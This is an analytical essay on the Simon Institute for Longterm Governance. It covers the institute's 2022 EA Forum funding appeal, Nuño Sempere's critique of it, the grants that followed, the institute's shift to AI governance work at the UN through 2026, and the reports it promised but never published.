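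The main scenario was nearly 28 times what the institute had received in its first year, though it looks more modest per person. The smallest scenario works out at CHF 150,000 per person per year, and at that rate CHF 4 million would pay seven people for almost four years. That roughly fits the founders' estimate that they could hire three to five people before having to pause and reorganise. They offered to share budgets on request but did not include a breakdown in the post.

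Seifert's salary was guaranteed only until June 2022, and the founders expected no major grant before the end of that month. Stauffer lived on his salary from the University of Geneva, so he was working the equivalent of about 1.4 full-time jobs. They had reapplied to EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and had also applied to the FTX Future Fund, a new longtermist funder backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

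One reader suggested a way for Stauffer to leave his university job at once. A regranter, someone who distributes a larger funder's money at their own discretion, could promise to pay the minimum if all the pending applications failed. The promise would cost nothing if another funder said yes. If the chance of that was 75%, for example, guaranteeing CHF 600,000 would cost CHF 150,000 on average.

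Seifert liked the idea and was already in touch with one possible guarantor, but he pointed out that roughly 600,000 was not a trivial sum. Stauffer's salary was also Seifert's safety net beyond the next six months or so, and had allowed him to give up his previous community-building grant. By mid-2022 the institute had more than $1.2 million from two other funders, according to its EA Forum topic page, so a guarantor would probably have paid little or nothing.

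### Sempere's objections

The longest criticism came from Nuño Sempere, who in 2021 had tentatively favoured two years of trial funding. He posted it from NegativeNuño, an account he had created for frank and possibly flawed criticism. He first asked whether the founders wanted an overly negative comment under Crocker's rules, by which people agree to hear criticism without the usual tact, and Seifert said yes. Sempere explained on the account's profile that harsh comments can make it seem that he thinks a project is worthless, but that he finds criticism most valuable for projects worth doing.

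Sempere's biggest doubt was whether the UN matters. A forecaster on the prize-winning team Samotsvety, he started from the assumption that it was mediocre and not very relevant, but he didn't know how far to defer to the founders, who knew it better. He noted that New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had not come out of a UN framework. The Biological Weapons Convention's small budget lowered his opinion of the UN's competence a good deal. He also thought the United States was reluctant to work through UN structures.

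The two treaties are weaker evidence than they look. New START is a single case, and negotiations at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention's member states set its budget, so the small amount reflects their priorities more than the competence of UN officials. But that may be worse for the institute, because governments that won't spend much on a treaty they have already joined may not do much about a UN report that mentions existential risk.

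Sempere also questioned the founders' claim that no single country can secure humanity against any of the key risks. He wrote that if the United States, China and maybe Britain avoided an arms race in AI, the world might be in a decent position on that risk. His example doesn't refute the claim, since it requires at least two countries, but it is a problem for the plan because two or three governments can make a deal without going through the UN.

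The founders asked for CHF 4 million to work on a UN process before they had argued in any detail that UN processes change what governments do. They made modest claims for the UN, describing it as a source of symbolism with some power to set agendas and design policy. In a footnote, they deferred a fuller justification to a separate post, which does not appear among the institute's Forum posts.

Sempere wanted to see that argument as a model. He had once tried and failed to find out how governments settled on the Sustainable Development Goals and how much the goals had affected American aid spending. He asked the founders to estimate how much better $4 million would make Our Common Agenda and how much money the agenda would influence. He built a rough model himself, in which the institute improves the agenda, the agenda improves the next development goals, and those goals improve foreign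 aid. He guessed that his version was wrong and asked for a "less fake" one.

An estimate like this would have been useful mainly because the founders would have had to spell out each link. The final number would have been less informative for donors. If the agenda ended up steering $43 billion of spending, the institute would have to improve the value of that spending by only one part in ten thousand to justify $4.3 million, and nobody can distinguish so small an effect from none. A model based on aid also leaves out the benefit the founders cared about most, a lower risk of catastrophe.

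His other main complaint was about the writing. He found the opening sections "fake-ish", could not tell what the institute's "mandates" from UN bodies involved, and vaguely felt that he didn't know how the founders spent most of their time. The founders had written that the institute could fill a gap in an "information-rich but time-scarce environment". Sempere suggested saying instead that it builds relationships with busy, somewhat altruistic bureaucrats, makes recommendations to them, and might one day help to create a treaty or a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He then asked whether that was what it did.

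The founders had said that they made no policy recommendations themselves. After reading a long review of the institute's work, Sempere could not tell whether they were thinking clearly but writing verbosely, or thinking unclearly. This mattered for the funding appeal because he took the small grant from EA Funds to mean that the fund did not really trust the founders' judgement, and he was not sure that the post would change that.

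The founders had partly agreed with Sempere in advance, writing in the same review that their theory of change was hard to understand without knowing Geneva and that outsiders still struggled to judge it. They had produced a lot but rarely promoted it, so people in EA could see almost none of it. They promised to publish more about their models later in 2022. Sempere thought the funding appeal would have been a good time to do so.

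Even so, he thought a grant made a lot of sense as hits-based giving, a bet on a rare large success, which he had already recommended for new organisations. Depending on the details, he found the work on Our Common Agenda and with the Swiss government fairly to very exciting, and he would have put it at the beginning. He would also have presented the institute as a young organisation that could experiment and change course. This argument supports the smallest of the three scenarios better than the other two, because two founders working for two years is close to the trial he had suggested in 2021.

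### What the founders answered

The founders had ended their review by inviting readers to question their plans and point out likely mistakes. Seifert thanked Sempere for his "very reasonable critiques" and said he had meant to respond in depth but kept finding better uses for his time. By then the institute had secured around two years of funding and was expanding. Seifert recommended its blog, but admitted that it was incomplete and written for a UN audience, and that Sempere might understandably remain undecided.

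That is a defensible choice for such a small team, especially once the money had arrived, but it left the two central questions unanswered in the thread, whether the UN matters and how the agenda would change anything. Some smaller questions were already answered in the review. Sempere had wondered whether the institute had mandates but no money, then found the Swiss government's CHF 50,000 further down. The founders had also listed what they meant to do on Our Common Agenda, but not exactly what the Secretary-General's office had asked of them.

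Another reader suggested that the institute keep concrete ideas ready to share with the right people, such as seaweed farming to secure food supplies in a crisis, or biochar, a kind of charcoal that improves soil and stores carbon. Nobody replied, although the founders had written that longtermists lacked robust policy ideas, especially at the international level.

Sempere later said of his comment that he did not think he had been exactly wrong, but he felt that he had shown too little respect for how hard it is to run an organisation, and that his bar was "in some sense inhuman". He said he would now give such feedback privately and make sure it came across as appreciative. Private feedback would have been kinder to the founders, but other donors reading the appeal would not have seen his questions.

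## What became of the plans after 2022

By July 2022 the Simon Institute had received $820,000 from the FTX Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's topic page. The total was nearly twice the $650,000 its founders needed for their smallest scenario, working full time for two years, and a little over a quarter of the $4.3 million they wanted for a larger team.

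The institute may not have received all of this money. The topic page took the $820,000 figure from the Future Fund's own list of grants, and a fund can announce a grant before paying it in full. The Future Fund collapsed with FTX in November 2022, and no record turned up showing whether the institute had the full amount by then or had to return any of it. That grant made up about two-thirds of the total, so the founders may have entered 2023 with either a comfortable budget or less than their smallest scenario.

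The institute survived. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who provides most of the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, gave it $364,000 in a later round. In 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,461,194 over two years, the institute's largest on public record. The four grants total about $3 million, or $2.2 million if FTX paid nothing.

Open Philanthropy gave the institute a general support grant, which it could spend as it chose, but categorized the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The grant page, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support*, describes the institute as a think tank that mitigates global catastrophic risks and promotes "agency for present and future generations". Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists the same grant but describes the institute as a think tank for international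 cooperation on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day).

Neither page gives the reasons for the grant. Nuño Sempere had advised funders to back new longtermist organisations for about two years and then drop most of them. A large funder chose to continue backing the institute three years after its launch, which counts in the institute's favour. But by 2024 the institute was doing different work from what Sempere had looked at, so the grant is weak evidence of whether the original plan had succeeded.

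### From general risks to AI

In April 2022 the founders preferred to work on risk governance in general rather than on specific threats such as advanced AI or engineered pathogens. They thought this suited international discussions better and would keep the institute from seeming partisan. Specialist teams for AI and biosecurity appeared only in their CHF 8 million scenario. In 2023 the institute narrowed its work to AI with much less money than that, so AI replaced the general programme rather than adding to it.

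Digital Watch's profile attributes the institute's shift to AI to a recognition that AI is "one of the most consequential technologies of our time", and the EA Forum's newer profile of the institute repeats the phrase. That is a good reason to work on AI, but it doesn't explain the timing, because the founders already counted advanced AI among the main threats in 2022, when they decided against specialising in it.

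The institute gave a fuller account in early 2023, in its submission to a UN consultation on the Global Digital Compact, a planned agreement on digital cooperation proposed in *Our Common Agenda*. In the submission, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* (2023), the institute wrote that it had held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" in the previous six months, with academics, national delegates, companies, international civil servants and civil society groups. AI governance came out of the workshops as an important subject for the compact. Staff then looked for gaps in what other organisations had submitted by 31 January 2023 and settled on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

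OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, in the middle of those six months. Officials who had found talk of existential risk off-putting could now try an AI system themselves, which probably weakened the founders' argument that a general approach suited international discussions better. The submission does not address their other argument, about seeming partisan. Funders' interest in AI may also have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and the change came before Open Philanthropy's grant.

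Two UN publications appeared during this transition, both in 2023. The first was *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study published by UNDRR for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework, the UN agreement on reducing disaster risk between 2015 and 2030. Digital Watch reports that the institute delivered the study and that it was the first UN report on its subject. The study still gives biotechnology as much prominence as AI. It argues that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits but no longer are, because technology now changes faster than governments can learn to manage it. It adds that existential risk and technological hazards both fall within the Sendai Framework.

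This last point may be the most useful for a diplomat. If a framework governments have already accepted covers such risks, officials can start work on them without negotiating a new treaty. The argument about speed is weaker. It gives a reason to think governments will handle new risks badly, but it can't show on its own that the risks are no longer small compared with the benefits.

The second publication was *Hazards with escalation potential*, the joint report that followed the workshop with CSER. Stauffer is the first of its seven authors and Seifert the last, and the other five come from UNDRR, the International Science Council, CSER and University College London. According to the terms of reference for UNDRR's follow-up review, UNDRR and the Science Council commissioned that review to build on the report, again in collaboration with the institute and CSER. The two bodies have now committed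 to two publications, which is real progress, though so far the work has mainly led to further reports.

### Making recommendations after all

The founders had held back from policy recommendations in both Forum posts. About a year after the second post, the institute's submission on the compact contained four:

- The UN should build up its expertise on AI. It could offer scholarships for experts from low- and middle-income countries to visit centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, and hire people to forecast what AI will be able to do.
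- An international forum should coordinate the organisations that audit advanced AI systems. The model was a forum for nuclear regulators at the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- Countries and companies should share reports of harm from AI in compatible formats, and support whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced systems.
- Standards bodies should agree on safety standards that work together across countries without having to be identical.

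This was a change of policy, but Seifert had written in the discussion under his and Stauffer's launch post that the institute's advocacy would probably become more concrete "with increasing experience and clout". The four proposals are also fairly cautious. Governments and companies would learn, share information and coordinate, but none of the proposals would by itself stop a company from building or releasing a system.

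In 2022 the founders thought longtermists lacked robust policy ideas, and the submission does not explain what changed. Some of its reasoning is also thin. It calls audits "a win-win" because companies are eager to prove they can be trusted, but they may be less eager when an audit threatens to delay a product. It also describes Constitutional AI, a method developed by the AI company Anthropic, as "a set of hard-coded rules", but Anthropic uses written principles to train the model. The error is minor, but explaining technical matters to diplomats was becoming the institute's main job.

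In April 2024, the institute wrote a seven-page response to the compact's first draft. The Forum user SebastianSchmidt (2024) summarised the response in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. According to this summary, the institute liked the draft's ambition and its precise commitments, which included four new bodies or mechanisms. But it wanted the text to distinguish advanced AI from narrow systems and to acknowledge how much the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain. It also noted that the draft left out where and how countries would make decisions about AI.

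Its most far-reaching request was for red lines, thresholds beyond which the risk from an AI system would be unacceptable. In 2021 Seifert had said that the institute's specific recommendations would concern only how decisions are made. Red lines concern what to allow, so by 2024 the institute was also advising on the content of an agreement. Digital Watch reports that the institute also gives individual policy actors private, tailored support, which is close to the quiet advocacy Michael Aird had suggested in 2021.

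The training programme changed in a similar way. Digital Watch lists a three-part series of AI briefings for national missions in Geneva, courses in English and French for missions in New York, and live demonstrations of AI systems. Diplomats could also attend sessions on compute governance, which means regulating AI through the computing power it needs. The original plan was to help officials reason better about any risk while other organisations supplied the information, but these courses supply information about one technology. That aim is more modest and probably easier to achieve, since a diplomat who has to negotiate a text on AI has an obvious use for the information.

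### The Summit and the two new AI bodies

The UN held the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024, a year later than the founders had expected (International Environment Forum, *Summit of the Future*). Governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact there. All 193 member states adopted the compact and committed to more cooperation on AI (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In August 2025, the General Assembly followed up by establishing an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for countries to discuss how to respond.

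The founders were therefore right in 2022 that *Our Common Agenda* had opened a window of opportunity. Governments adopted texts that covered subjects the founders cared about, and the compact led to two permanent bodies. The institute's own contribution is much harder to determine. Its 2023 submission proposed neither the panel nor the dialogue. SebastianSchmidt counted hundreds of contributions to the compact, from senders as different as China and Microsoft. When governments negotiated the panel's design in 2025, the institute recommended structures for it, but so did others, including an Oxford group in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

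Digital Watch says the institute "supported actors" who worked on the compact, the panel and the dialogue, but it does not name any clause or decision that changed as a result. It also does not mention an alliance of supportive states like the one in the 2022 plan. Diplomats rarely credit those who advise them in private, so the institute may have had more influence than anyone can document, but donors have no way to check.

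The institute set one goal that outsiders can compare with events. In 2025 it invited people in San Francisco to discuss its work, and 39 attended. In the announcement, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, it said its priority until September 2025 was a scientific panel that could quickly build consensus on new capabilities and risks and had "buy-in from both the US and China". The General Assembly created the panel in time, but American support was doubtful. On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the dialogue, the United States came out against it in the Security Council, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. In 2022, Sempere had listed American reluctance to work through the UN among his doubts.

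The San Francisco announcement also shows how difficult it is to stay neutral between the United States and China. It praises the institute's "neutral facilitation" and mentions that the institute was exploring ways to support mediation between the two countries. It then argues that the West needs to "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check" and that the American government would serve its own objectives by explaining its actions better. A Chinese diplomat who read this would have grounds to doubt the institute as a mediator, though the hosts may have written some of it and the argument for more diplomacy is reasonable. The founders had earlier worried about describing their work differently to different audiences, and that worry is more serious when the audiences are rivals.

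According to the United Nations, the panel has 40 members from every region and has since produced a preliminary report for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. No account was found of the institute's part in that meeting or of any other UN role in 2026. Its last documented role was in 2025, when it advised on the design of the two bodies and ran workshops to support the negotiations.

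By September 2026 the UN was a more obvious place to discuss AI than when Sempere asked whether it mattered. Stokel-Walker reported that the heads of several leading AI companies had backed slower development, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman was due to brief the Security Council. It was still unclear whether the UN could turn such talk into action.

### The promised reports

The founders had also promised to account for their work in public. Four documents would have done most of this:

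- a more systematic assessment of the institute's impact, due in the third quarter of 2022;
- a post on why working with the UN is worthwhile;
- the board's verdict on whether the institute had succeeded or failed, due by mid-March 2023;
- an evaluation of its work on *Our Common Agenda*, due after the Summit.

None of the four turned up. The institute may have written some of them for its board or funders, or published them somewhere obscure. But readers of the two Forum posts would have expected to hear about them. The founders wrote in 2022 that they wanted to post on the Forum more often, but no later post turned up.

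The board evidently did not close the institute, since it went on raising money and hosting workshops. The board's verdict could still have been anything from clear success to a failure that the founders could correct by changing course. The institute narrowed its work to AI in the same year that the verdict was due, so the board may have influenced the decision, but this is a guess. The founders had planned to reconsider their direction after the Summit but changed it beforehand, which may be why evaluating the older plan seemed less urgent.

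The missing case for the UN is harder to excuse. Sempere had asked for it, the founders had called it important for the community, and it would still have been useful after the turn to AI.

The institute still presents itself to donors in the effective altruism community, but in places other than Forum reports. Its page on Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, still gives the institute's purpose as mitigating global catastrophic risks, with AI as the current focus. Its newsletter, roughly quarterly in 2021, is now monthly. The Forum's newer profile of the institute links to its full fundraising history.
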